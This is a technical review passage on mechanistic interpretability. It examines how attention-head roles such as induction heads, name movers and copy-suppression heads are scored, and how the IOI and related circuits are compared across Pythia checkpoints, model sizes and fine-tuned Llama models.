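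The duplicate-token and induction scores use random tokens that repeat, so repetition is the only pattern a head can use. Take the sequence "red cup sky red cup sky". At the second "red", a duplicate-token head attends to the first "red", three places back. An induction head attends to "cup", two places back, because "cup" followed the first "red". For a sequence of *L* tokens that occurs twice, Tigges and colleagues define a head's duplicate-token score as its average attention *L* places back, and its induction score as its average attention *L* − 1 places back.

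*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) introduced the induction score under the name "prefix matching". Its test sequence is 25 random tokens repeated four times, and the number of copies affects the scale of the score. In the fourth copy, a head may divide its attention among three matching positions, so a plain average over positions can't exceed about 0.5, whereas with two copies it can reach 1. Some heads that match prefixes in real text would also get unusually low scores if the test sequence had no marker at the start.

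Olsson and colleagues' definition also requires an induction head to copy, meaning that it raises the logit of the token it attends to. An attention pattern can't show this, and studies differ on whether to test for it. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses both an attention score and a copying score. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses only prefix matching, on the grounds that many less relevant heads also copy. In Llama-3-8B, it found that about 3% of heads (some 30 of 1,024) scored 0.3 or higher, with a maximum of 0.98. Two studies could therefore disagree about which heads are induction heads before they compare any models.

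### Scores from weights

Wang and colleagues tested for name movers with the OV matrix, the product of a head's value and output matrices. They took the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP block, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and converted the result into logits. This simulates a head that attends only to the name. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which that name has one of the five highest logits. All three name movers in GPT-2 small scored above 95%, while an average head scored less than 20%.

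Reversing the sign of the OV matrix gives a negative copy score. The negative name movers scored 98% on it, while an average head scored 12%. The two copy scores therefore distinguish the two kinds of name mover, which can be hard to tell apart by their attention patterns.

For successor heads, Tigges and colleagues reimplemented a score that Gould and colleagues had introduced in 2023. It uses the matrix

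$$M = W_U\,W_{OV}\,\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

where *W<sub>E</sub>* turns tokens into vectors, MLP<sub>0</sub> is the first MLP block and *W<sub>U</sub>* turns vectors into logits. For each pair of tokens *x* and *y*, *M* gives the amount by which the head raises *y* when it attends to *x*. The test pairs are numbers, days and months, such as "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". A head gets a pair right if it raises the correct successor more than any other item in the dataset, and its succession score is the share of pairs it gets right.

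The copy and succession scores depend only on how the head ranks tokens, so dividing the OV matrix by 100 would leave both unchanged, even though the head would then write almost nothing. Both also describe what a head would do if it attended to a certain token, which it may never do. Comparing a weight score with behaviour on real text helps to check this. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) did so for head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers. The head's weights imply that, for 85% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token would make it one of the ten the head suppresses most. In real text, the same was true in 78% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token.

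Olsson and colleagues found similar agreement for induction heads in small models without MLP blocks, where behavioural scores for prefix matching and copying correlated well with measures computed from the weights. They define induction heads by behaviour because weights are much harder to analyse in larger models with MLP blocks.

### Scores from ablation

McDougall and colleagues also measured how much of head 10.7's effect comes from copy suppression. In copy suppression, earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared, and the head attends back to that token and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the head suppresses a second "love".

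To compute the score, they ablate everything the head does except copy suppression. They keep its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts will come next, and from each of these they keep only the part that lowers that token's own logit. They then measure how far the model's predictions move from the original ones, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The comparison is with a mean ablation of the head's whole direct effect on the output:

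$$\text{copy-suppression score} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{all but copy suppression ablated}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{whole head ablated}}}$$

Head 10.7 scored 76.9%. The score is a fraction of the head's own effect, so a head with a small effect can score as high as one with a large effect.

| Role | Test material | Source of the score | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Ordinary text | Attention pattern | It attends one token back |
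| Duplicate-token head | Repeated random tokens | Attention pattern | It attends to the earlier copy of the current token |
| Induction head | Repeated random tokens | Attention pattern | It attends to the token after the earlier copy |
| Name mover | Names in prompts | Mostly weights | It would raise a name it attended to |
| Successor head | Numbers, days, months | Weights | It would raise the next item in a series |
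| Copy-suppression head | Ordinary text | Ablation | Most of its effect comes from suppressing repeated tokens |

Ablation can also measure how much a head matters, but the result depends on what the researcher holds fixed. In their small models, Olsson and colleagues mostly reported ablations that preserve attention patterns. They ran the model once to record every pattern, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and forced all later heads to use the recorded patterns. This leaves out the head's influence on where later heads attend. A previous-token head helps an induction head find the right token, so this test could make the previous-token head look nearly irrelevant.

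Full ablation has a different problem in that later heads compensate for the ablated ones, as the backup name movers do. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers on IOI, 39% of the compensation came from the two negative name movers having less to suppress.

### What role labels keep and discard

In the 16-head example, matching by role labels the three stages as a duplicate-token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover in both circuits, so node and edge IoU both rise to 1. When one head takes over a role from another, as in Pythia-160m, this no longer counts as a change.

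The late circuit has two name movers, while the early one has only one. To account for this difference, a researcher can count the heads in each role in both circuits, then divide the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones. The counts are 1, 1 and 1 for the early circuit and 1, 1 and 2 for the late one, so the overlap is 3/4. For edges, the early circuit has one connection into the S-inhibition head, one into the name mover and one into the output, while the late circuit has one, two and two, so the overlap is 3/5. Head counts are likely to differ systematically between models of different sizes, since Tigges and colleagues found that larger Pythia models tend to use more heads for the same role.

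Comparing role labels alone also misses changes in how importance is distributed across roles. Suppose the duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name-mover roles have 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 of the total importance in the early circuit and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in the late one. The plain role overlap is still 1, but the score-weighted Jaccard similarity is 0.7/1.3, or 0.54. Adding up importance by role before comparing the circuits would reveal this shift while still ignoring a swap between two heads with the same role.

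When the list of roles is short, two circuits can easily have a high overlap by chance. If each role has at least one head in 90% of circuits, whatever the task, two unrelated circuits will have an average role IoU of 0.82. A circuit for a different task is a good control, as it is for overlap by index.

### Previous-token heads across Pythia seeds and sizes

Trott used the previous-token score, which he calls 1-back attention, to see whether a role appears at the same time and place in different models. He studied 36 models (nine seeds each of Pythia-14m, 70m, 160m and 410m) at 16 checkpoints. He scored every head on sentences from ten English stories and tracked the highest score in each model.

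The timing was consistent. In all four sizes, the highest score rose sharply at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A curve based only on the training step, ignoring seed and size, explained 95% of the variation. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for different sizes. But any two curves that start low, rise and level off will correlate strongly, so the shared timing of the rise is better evidence than the correlations.

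The position of the strongest heads varied more. In Pythia-14m, they formed in the third layer in some seeds and the fourth in others. Across model sizes, they showed only a weak tendency to be in the middle layers. The findings on position also did not hold when Trott scored each head by the ratio of its 1-back attention to its attention to the current token, although the findings on timing did.

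The maximum previous-token score across heads rose earlier, more steeply and to a higher peak in larger models. Some of this could come from taking the maximum over more heads, since Pythia-14m has 24 heads and Pythia-410m has 384. Suppose each head had an independent 3% chance of becoming a strong previous-token head. About 52% of models with 24 heads would have at least one, as would practically every model with 384. The average peak would then be higher in larger models even though their individual heads were no more likely to specialize. The first head to specialize would also tend to do so earlier in a model with 384 heads than in one with 24.

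To check whether the larger model's peak is higher only because it has more heads, a researcher can repeatedly draw 24 of its heads at random and take the maximum of each draw. If the larger model still has the higher peak, the number of heads doesn't explain the difference.

Trott points out that the study measured only where the heads attend. It did not test whether they affect the models' predictions.

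### Whether a head keeps its role when the wording changes

If the test sentences can't distinguish two roles, a head may seem to have one when it has the other. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, faced this problem with ambiguous words such as "lamb", which means an animal in "friendly lamb" and meat in "marinated lamb". They looked for heads that attend from the noun to the word that settles its meaning. To measure how well a model separated the meanings, they calculated the distance between the noun's vectors in two sentences, then how much of the variation in human relatedness ratings this distance explained. By the end of training, it explained 15% of the variation for Pythia-14m and 52% for Pythia-410m.

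In Pythia-14m, the strongest candidate was head 2 of layer 3 (counting from one), which gave the disambiguating word 76% of its attention on average. Its attention to that word also rose at about the same time as the model's performance. But the disambiguating word always came directly before the noun, so an ordinary previous-token head would have looked much the same. Rivière and Trott therefore ran three further tests:

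- They subtracted each head's general 1-back attention from its attention to the disambiguating word.
- They separated the two words with a nearly meaningless phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb".
- They used a verb or another noun to settle the meaning, as in "He swung the bat" and "The pond was drained".

Head 2 of layer 3 passed the subtraction test but failed the second test. In "friendly sort of lamb", it attended mostly to "of", while head 1 of layer 3 still attended to "friendly". When the disambiguating word was a verb or noun, almost entirely different heads in Pythia-14m attended to it. In Pythia-410m, several heads kept attending to the disambiguating word when its position or part of speech changed.

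Rivière and Trott suggest that larger models may have room for more abstract functions. The maximum effect could also contribute, because a model with 16 times as many heads has more chances of containing one that passes every test. A fairer comparison would give the share of heads that pass in each model, or again use random draws of 24 heads.

The heads that behaved most consistently also had little effect on the task. Rivière and Trott set the query and key weights of the chosen heads to zero, so that the heads could no longer direct their attention, and did the same to other heads in the same layers as a control. The loss of performance relative to the control was about 30 times larger in Pythia-14m than in Pythia-410m. In Pythia-410m's final layer, where the model did best on the task, the loss did not differ reliably from the control. A high role score is therefore poor evidence of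 a large effect on the task. The role may still be important in Pythia-410m, because one head is a much smaller share of a 384-head model and other heads may do the same job.

The link seems stronger for induction heads. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) compared heads' role scores with their importance for language tasks in OPT-66B. Heads that mattered little for the tasks had low prefix-matching scores. Heads that mattered when the prompt contained worked examples generally had higher scores than heads that mattered without examples.

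### A role without a standard score

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) tried to match heads across models by a role that had no existing test. They gave six models prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". They scored each head by activation patching, inserting its output from a "Yes" prompt into a run on the same prompt with the numbers swapped. An effect of 1 would mean that one head moved the answer fully from "No" to "Yes".

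| Model | Two strongest heads (effect) | Relative depth of the strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7b | 17.1 (0.32), 17.11 (0.28) | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3b | 24.5 (0.37), 24.7 (0.20) | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4b | 22.5 (0.33), 23.0 (0.17) | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 18.15 (0.22), 20.1 (0.13) | 0.64 |
| Llama-3-8b | 15.4 (0.23), 13.21 (0.09) | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 25.8 (0.08), 38.14 (0.07) | 0.60 |

Bhardia and colleagues then checked whether these heads create the "greater than" signal or pass on an existing one by plotting the residual stream along the two directions in which it varied most. In the Qwen models, "Yes" and "No" prompts were mixed together before the strongest head's layer and clearly separate after it. In Llama, they were already separate two layers before the strongest head, and in Gemma they began to separate about seven layers before it. They conclude that one or two heads create the signal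 in the Qwen models, and that the other two models spread the computation over many components.

The match within the Qwen family is fairly convincing, since the heads have similar effects and lie at similar relative depths. The contrast with the other families is less convincing. A plot of two directions can miss a signal that lies along a third, so the Qwen models might also represent the answer before the layer in question. Bhardia and colleagues say that no head in Llama or Gemma stands out sharply, which is true of Gemma, but Llama's strongest head has 2.6 times the effect of the next one, compared with 1.7 times in Qwen2.5-7b.

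Even within the Qwen family, the heads' functions match better than their connections. In the two smallest models, the strongest measured connection into the main head came from a head two to four layers earlier, with effects of 0.25 and 0.15. In Qwen2.5-7b, the strongest came from layer 0, with an effect of only 0.04.

### Thresholds and borrowed role lists

To label a head, researchers must choose a minimum score. Tigges and colleagues required a score above 10% for name movers and copy-suppression heads, and an above-average score for induction and duplicate-token heads. They acknowledge that such thresholds can be arbitrary but argue that using the same ones at every checkpoint still allows a fair comparison.

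The 10% threshold for name movers is very low. Wang and colleagues reported only that an average head in GPT-2 small had a copy score below 20%, so an ordinary head might pass. Tigges and colleagues also required an effect on the logit difference, which probably excludes many of the heads that pass the threshold. Requiring heads to score above their model's average complicates comparisons between models because the average differs. A head with an induction score of 0.05 would qualify in a model where the average is 0.03, but not in one where it is 0.08.

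A threshold can also make a small change look like a large one. If a head's score falls from 0.11 to 0.09, it loses its label even though its behaviour has hardly changed. Tigges and colleagues avoided this when following roles over training by adding up the scores of all the heads in the circuit. But twelve heads scoring 0.1 each give a higher total than one head scoring 0.95. The total can also fall because a head has left the circuit, even if that head's score stays the same. Reporting the number of heads above two or three thresholds would help separate these cases.

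The list of roles usually comes from one well-studied model, which for IOI is GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 Medium, they found that some heads with a direct effect on the answer didn't attend to the two names, unlike the name movers in GPT-2 small. Heads like these may end up unclassified, and leaving them out would make the two models look more alike than they are. Reporting how much of the total effect comes from unclassified heads would show how well the list fits the second model.

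A head's role can also carry over to another model while its effect on the task reverses. In GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the correct name, which hurts performance on IOI. Tigges and colleagues found that these heads improve performance in the Pythia models, where both names are already strong predictions when the heads act. The heads suppress the name that has occurred more often, which is the wrong answer.

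A head often needs more than one label. In the IOI circuit, for example, induction heads pass on the position of the repeated name instead of predicting the next token. Before the ablation that brings them into use, four of the circuit's eight backup name movers closely resemble ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, and the other two mostly copy the wrong name. Conversely, McDougall and colleagues argue that "negative name mover" and "anti-induction head", two labels from different tests, both describe copy suppression. Keeping all of a head's scores and its measured effect on the task would let researchers match heads like these without assigning each to a single category.

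## Comparing a circuit's causal steps across Pythia checkpoints and sizes

Role labels describe heads one at a time. Two models can both contain S-inhibition heads and name movers even if the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads in only one of them. To compare such dependencies for IOI across the Pythia models, Tigges and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly each group of heads affects the next. They also measured node overlap and tracked the roles of individual heads. The nodes kept changing throughout training and some roles moved from one head to another, but the causal steps stayed much the same.

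### The circuits

Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints. Eleven cover the first 512 training steps, and the other 143 come every 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) up to 300 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues extracted circuits at every checkpoint for models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, they measured only task performance because extraction would have taken too much compute.

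| Task | Example prompt | Preferred continuation | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | "Mary" over "John" | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | "he" over "she" | 70 |
| Greater-Than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | 33 or higher | 200 |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | "are" over "is" | 200 |

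They scored the edges with EAP-IG and used a binary search to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. A binary search tests one size, then continues among the larger or smaller sizes depending on the result. This works reliably only if adding edges never lowers performance. Some edges do lower it, so the search can settle on quite different sizes for two similar checkpoints. Circuits from the earliest checkpoints mean little, since a model that can't do the task has almost no performance to preserve.

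### Node overlap during training

The first comparison uses the Jaccard similarity between the nodes of a checkpoint's circuit and those of earlier circuits. Tigges and colleagues smoothed the results with an exponentially weighted moving average, in which each new value counts for half and the previous average for the other half:

$$s_t = 0.5\,s_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_t$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the similarity at checkpoint *t* and *s<sub>t</sub>* is the smoothed value. Suppose four successive similarities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. The smoothed values are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.75. A sudden replacement of half the circuit now looks like a moderate dip followed by a gradual recovery, although the raw similarity recovered at once. (The formula printed in the paper averages *x<sub>t</sub>* with the previous raw value, *x*<sub>t−1</sub>, which would make the fourth value 0.6. The recursive version fits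 the paper's description of a weighting over all previous checkpoints.)

After this smoothing, larger models had higher similarity and fewer sharp drops. The curves for Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m fluctuated the most, and the gendered-pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training.

The similarity curve can stay high even when a circuit changes a lot, if the change is slow. Suppose a circuit has 100 nodes, and five of them, chosen at random, are replaced at every checkpoint. Each circuit has a similarity of 95/105, or 0.90, with the one before it. But after 50 checkpoints, only about eight of the original nodes remain, and the similarity with the first circuit is about 0.04. The moving average would stay at 0.90 throughout. Its four most recent values carry 94% of the weight, and in the later part of a Pythia run they span only about 8 billion tokens.

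Tigges and colleagues therefore also compared every circuit with the one at the final checkpoint. These curves fluctuated more, which they took as a sign that components swap in and out at every checkpoint, but the curves rose over training. The rise is weak evidence that the model was settling on a particular circuit, because the final circuit has a similarity of 1 with itself, and similarity with the last circuit would also rise steadily in the example above, where the circuit never settles. A curve that flattened well before the end of training would be better evidence.

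When the researchers weighted edges by their scores, similarity with the final circuit rose more smoothly and stayed high towards the end. Much of the fluctuation in the node curves therefore probably comes from low-scoring parts near the cut-off. The study does not report repeating the extraction with new prompts at a few checkpoints, which would have helped to test this.

### Roles that move between heads

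The second comparison tracks what individual heads do. It showed that in Pythia-160m, head 4.6 stopped acting as a name mover and head 11.0 replaced head 5.9 as a successor head, while the model still performed well on both IOI and Greater-Than.

Across the models, the total successor score of the heads in the circuit eventually declined, but performance on Greater-Than did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that this performance may have come from fewer heads, each with a larger effect on the logits. They also suggest self-repair, in which some heads compensate when others stop contributing, but they left it for later work. The timing of the switch from head 5.9 to head 11.0 is consistent with self-repair but does not establish it. Ablating head 5.9 at a checkpoint before the switch would test this directly, by showing whether head 11.0 starts to promote successors.

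These comparisons depend on accurate labels. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that runs experiments on attention heads and describes what each one does. Its descriptions often disagreed with published labels, and in some cases the published label was doubtful. Tigges and colleagues had called head 2.6 of Pythia-160m a previous-token head, but in 150 samples of ordinary text the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

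Haklay and colleagues also tested published groups of heads without relying on human descriptions. They swapped weights between two heads of the same model, first the matrices that set attention and then those that set the output, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If two heads do the same job, the change should be small. They used these measurements to calculate a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when heads are more interchangeable with others in their own group than with those in the nearest other group. The published IOI groups scored 0.21 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in Pythia-160m, while random groups in Pythia-160m averaged −0.24. The Pythia groups reflect real similarities between heads, but they are not sharply separated.

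### Three ratios for the IOI circuit

For the third comparison, Tigges and colleagues first used path patching to identify the IOI circuit in Pythia-160m at the end of training. The circuit works much as it does in GPT-2 small. Some heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads steer the name-mover heads' attention away from it, and the name-mover heads copy the other name. Copy-suppression heads also help in this last step, without depending on the S-inhibition heads.

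For each step, the researchers asked how much of the total effect comes from heads of the expected types:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\sum_{h \in C}\lvert E(h \to R)\rvert}{\sum_{\text{all } h}\lvert E(h \to R)\rvert}$$

*R* is the receiver, *C* is the set of heads with the right label, and *E*(*h* → *R*) is the change in the logit difference from patching head *h* only along its path to *R*.

| Receiver | Heads that count | How a head qualifies |
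|---|---|---|
| The logits | Name movers, copy-suppression heads | Role score above 10% |
| The name movers | S-inhibition heads | Ablating the positional signal passes three tests |
| The S-inhibition heads | Induction heads, duplicate-token heads | Above-average score for either role |

The test for S-inhibition heads is the strictest. A head passes only if ablating its information about the repeated name's position lowers the logit difference, reduces the name movers' attention to the correct name, and increases their attention to the repeated one.

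Tigges and colleagues calculated the ratios for models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, starting once every type of head had appeared in the circuit. They tested every later checkpoint of Pythia-160m and about a third of the checkpoints of the larger models. The ratios were generally above 50%, and the ratio for the final step was above 70%. None of them shifted dramatically when heads changed roles. The researchers concluded that the algorithm remains stable even when different heads carry it out.

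### Why the ratios are steadier than the heads

The three comparisons are not equally strict. Node overlap falls whenever one head replaces another, but the ratios can stay the same because the researchers reclassified the heads at every checkpoint.

Suppose that, early in training, heads A and B are the only name movers and have effects of 1.5 and 0.6 on the logits, while all the unclassified heads together have an effect of 0.7. The ratio of the name movers' effect to the total is 2.1/2.8, or 75%. Later, the name movers are heads C, D and E, with effects of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the unclassified heads have an effect of 0.5. The ratio is now 1.5/2.0, which is still 75%, even though the name movers are all different heads, there are three instead of two, and the total effect has fallen by 29%.

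This is partly the purpose of the measure, since different heads can carry out the same algorithm. Tigges and colleagues point out that the ratio would also fall if heads with an unknown function took over a step, so it could have revealed a new mechanism, but it did not reveal one.

The more heads qualify, the higher the ratio would be by chance. The threshold is loosest in the first step, where a head needs only an above-average score for one of two roles. If a quarter of the heads were above average as induction heads and a quarter as duplicate-token heads, independently of each other, about 44% of all heads would qualify. If the effects on the S-inhibition heads were spread across heads regardless of role, the expected ratio would also be about 44%, not far below the 50% that the measured ratios generally exceeded. The researchers inspected the attention patterns of the heads that passed,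 which probably removed some spurious ones. They used the simple threshold test because the heads involved can be spread widely through the model.

Shuffling the role labels among heads in the same layer and recalculating the ratio would give a chance baseline for each step. Another control is to keep the list of heads fixed across checkpoints. Suppose the name movers from the final checkpoint account for 75% of the effect there but only 20% at an earlier checkpoint, while the ratio for reclassified heads is 75% at both. Then the function has persisted but different heads perform it. If the fixed-list ratio is also 75% at the earlier checkpoint, the heads have persisted too. Reporting both ratios would connect the second and third comparisons, and both can be calculated from the same path-patching results.

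The ratios also add up absolute values, so they don't distinguish effects that help the task from effects that harm it. The researchers did include only heads that helped, at least for the final step, but the effect of a fixed set of heads can change direction during training. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports an example from the OLMo-2 models. The task's prompts use labels either once or twice, and the model should not output a label when it has no repetition to copy. In the fully trained 1-billion-parameter model, removing 16 duplicate-token heads raised the share of such prompts on which the model output a label from 17% to 73%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the effect had the same direction early in training but the opposite direction at the end.

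### Before and after the stable period

Measuring the ratios only after every type of head has appeared leaves out the period in which the algorithm forms. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied that period in *Copying Before Suppression* and found that the models temporarily do worse than chance at IOI. After about 4 billion tokens, Pythia-160m preferred the correct name on only 32% of prompts, even though its general text prediction was improving. The same dip appeared in nine more training runs of the model with a different seed, data order or starting weights.

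The researchers traced the dip to two processes that develop at different times. They first identified 21 of the model's 144 heads that seemed to favour the repeated name at that checkpoint. On new prompts, replacing these heads' outputs with an average from prompts without repetition improved the logit difference by 0.80. When the researchers changed only what the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, the heads favoured the substituted name instead, which showed that they had been copying the wrong name.

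Head 8.9, which later does most to suppress the repeated name, was almost inactive at this point. It put less than 1% of its attention on the second mention of that name. A thousand steps later it put 85% there, and the model's performance was recovering.

The information at the second mention therefore changes from harmful to essential. At the low point, replacing the residual stream there with the state from a prompt without the repetition raised the logit difference by 0.95. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered it by 4.12. Random vectors of the same length had almost identical effects, so the effects came from losing the original information rather than from the content of its replacement. Dahiya and Blondin found similar reversals in two GPT-2 models and in OLMo-1B, although they don't claim that all these models share one circuit.

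This is consistent with the stability that Tigges and colleagues found later in the same models' training, but it limits their claim to the period after the circuit has formed. An explanation of the finished circuit would have been wrong about Pythia-160m at 4 billion tokens, when the model had learned to copy names but had barely begun to suppress the wrong one.

Circuits can also change late in training. Li and Subramani tracked how much OLMo-2-1B depends on its IOI circuit by measuring the damage from ablating it. Their measure was between 50% and 70% in the main stage of training, from 9 billion tokens on. It was only 9% to 13% after each of two short final stages, in which developers trained the model on 51 billion tokens of selected data while reducing the learning rate. The model may have adopted a new mechanism, or the circuit may have shrunk, since its components have to recur in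 95% of prompts and the share that did so also fell after the final stages. Either way, a circuit that is stable through most of pretraining may not survive a change in the training data.

### Larger models and larger circuits

The three ratios were also high in the larger Pythia models, which suggests that the same three steps operate at every size from 160 million parameters up. The relevant heads appeared at similar times across sizes. Name movers emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens in all models, during or just before the improvement on IOI. Models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned IOI fastest, while the two largest learned it at about the same rate as Pythia-160m. Tigges and colleagues suggest that a limit on how quickly these heads can form may limit how quickly a model learns the task.

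The ratios do not show that Pythia-160m's circuit has no duplicate-token heads. The first ratio combines these heads with induction heads, so a model that relies on induction heads alone can score as high as one that uses both. Separate ratios for the two types would show the difference.

Circuits also tended to have more nodes in larger models. The correlation between a model's parameter count and its average circuit size was 0.72 for IOI and for subject–verb agreement, 0.9 for Greater-Than and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. With only six Pythia models in this range of sizes, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the one for Greater-Than does.

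Tigges and colleagues interpret the growth as several heads sharing a role that one head fills in a smaller model. But a model with more parameters doesn't always have more heads. Pythia-1b has only 128 heads, each wider than the 384 in Pythia-410m. Comparing the fraction of each model's nodes that belongs to the circuit would help show whether roles are spread over more heads or the circuit is larger simply because the model has more nodes. Circuit size also fluctuated considerably during training, with no clear pattern across models or tasks, so an average over checkpoints can hide large changes.

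### Factual recall in OLMo-7B

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, studied a different kind of task, factual recall, in OLMo-7B, a model from another family. They tested the model on 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada, at 40 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion training tokens and again at the end of training, after 2,731 billion.

Path patching at every checkpoint would have taken too much compute for a model of this size, so the researchers used information flow routes, which trace back from a predicted token to the components that contributed most to it. The method uses no corrupted prompts or ablations, so the circuits show which components contribute to the residual stream, but not whether the prediction depends on those contributions.

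The roles are different from those in the IOI studies too. They describe how widely a head contributes, not what it does. A general head appears in the circuits for more than 10% of all tokens, on average. A relation-answer head passes that threshold only on the answers for one type of fact, such as capitals, and an answer-specific head only on the answer to a particular fact. (A fourth role, for heads active mainly on the subjects and answers, was rare.)

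| Role | Heads at the start | Heads at the end | Chance of keeping the role until the next checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 | 95% |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 | 72% |
| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 | 48% |
| Inactive | 911 | 601 | 96% |

Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model relies first on general heads and later adds specialized ones, which change roles often. The answer-specific heads at the last checkpoint before the final model had an IoU of only 0.2 with those in the final model. They take this as evidence of high turnover until the end of training, but the two checkpoints are 1,893 billion tokens apart, or 69% of the training run.

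The transition probabilities suggest that most of the turnover comes from heads repeatedly losing and regaining the role. Neighbouring checkpoints are mostly 21 billion tokens apart. If 48% of answer-specific heads keep the role from one checkpoint to the next and the number of such heads stays about the same, neighbouring checkpoints will have an IoU of about 0.32. After a gap about 90 times as long, the IoU is still 0.2, four times the 0.05 expected by chance. If heads kept leaving the role permanently at the same rate, the overlap would have fallen to chance long before then. Some heads probably keep the role for a long time, while many others stay near the threshold.

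Under this definition, heads are likely to gain and lose the answer-specific role between checkpoints, because a head can qualify by appearing in the circuit for a single fact. General heads have to pass an average over all 160 facts, which is much less sensitive to changes in any one of them. General heads may therefore look more stable than specialized ones partly because their role is averaged over more prompts. Hakimi and colleagues say that reasonable changes to the threshold left the overall trends intact, but varying the threshold doesn't test this explanation.

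The MLP blocks looked more stable than the heads, but the researchers caution that a block tends to look general because it combines many neurons. They also set the threshold for MLP blocks at 90% instead of 10%.

Both studies found that heads changed roles while the model kept performing well. But the OLMo study didn't measure anything like the path-patching ratios, so it can't show whether the steps of factual recall stayed the same. Hakimi and colleagues also couldn't repeat their analysis on Pythia because, they note, information flow routes don't work with models whose attention layers and MLP blocks run in parallel.

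### Running one model's circuit in another

When two models have the same architecture and one started from the other's weights, a researcher can transfer the circuit itself instead of comparing descriptions. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* with Llama-7B and three fine-tuned copies of it. They used an entity-binding task in which the model has to name the contents of one of seven boxes.

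The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. They then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the outputs of all its other heads with averages.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, Llama-7B's circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
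| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Developers trained Goat-7B by adding small low-rank updates to the weights, and FLoat-7B by adjusting the weights directly. Random circuits of the same size scored almost zero, so the transfer depends on which 72 heads are used. But the MLP blocks kept running in every test, so the results provide little evidence about changes inside them.

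Overlap would have made the match look worse. The new circuit that Prakash and colleagues extracted from Goat-7B had 175 heads. Each circuit is made up of four groups, and 54 heads appeared in the same group in both circuits, for an IoU of 0.28. The difference in circuit size alone limits the IoU to 0.41.

The researchers took the larger circuit as a sign that fine-tuning adds components. But they started with the 90 highest-scoring heads in Llama-7B and the 200 highest-scoring in Goat-7B before removing redundant ones, so the difference in size partly reflects how many heads they started with. When they tested Goat-7B's circuit in the original Llama-7B, it reached an accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.66 for both the full model and Llama-7B's own circuit. This suggests that at least some of the supposedly added heads could already contribute to the task before fine-tuning.

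Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching to find which parts of the fine-tuned models account for their improvement. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompt, then replaced the outputs of a group of heads in the original with the outputs of the same heads in the fine-tuned model. If accuracy rises, that group accounts for some of the improvement. Patching the heads that retrieve the correct box's contents raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned models. Patching the heads that pass on the box's position also raised accuracy substantially. The transfer would have failed if fine-tuning had changed how these heads encode information, because the rest of Llama-7B could not have used the inserted vectors.

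Haklay and colleagues later found that several of the heads labelled as fetching the contents don't do so consistently. This weakens the description of the group more than it weakens the transfer result, which depends on the heads' outputs, not their label.

Dahiya and Blondin moved weights instead of activations. They took the head that suppresses the repeated name in a fully trained Pythia model and copied its weights into the same head at the early checkpoint where IOI performance was lowest. They left the rest of the early model unchanged.

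| Model | Logit difference before | After the transplant | Share of the gap to the final model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | −0.75 | 0.85 | 35% |
| Pythia-410m | −0.70 | 1.88 | 68% |
| Pythia-1b | −0.54 | 0.98 | 41% |

The early models could evidently use a head that had trained for far longer, so they must already have had much of the information it reads and the directions it writes in. Ratios and role scores cannot measure this compatibility. The rest of the gap must come from changes elsewhere in the model.

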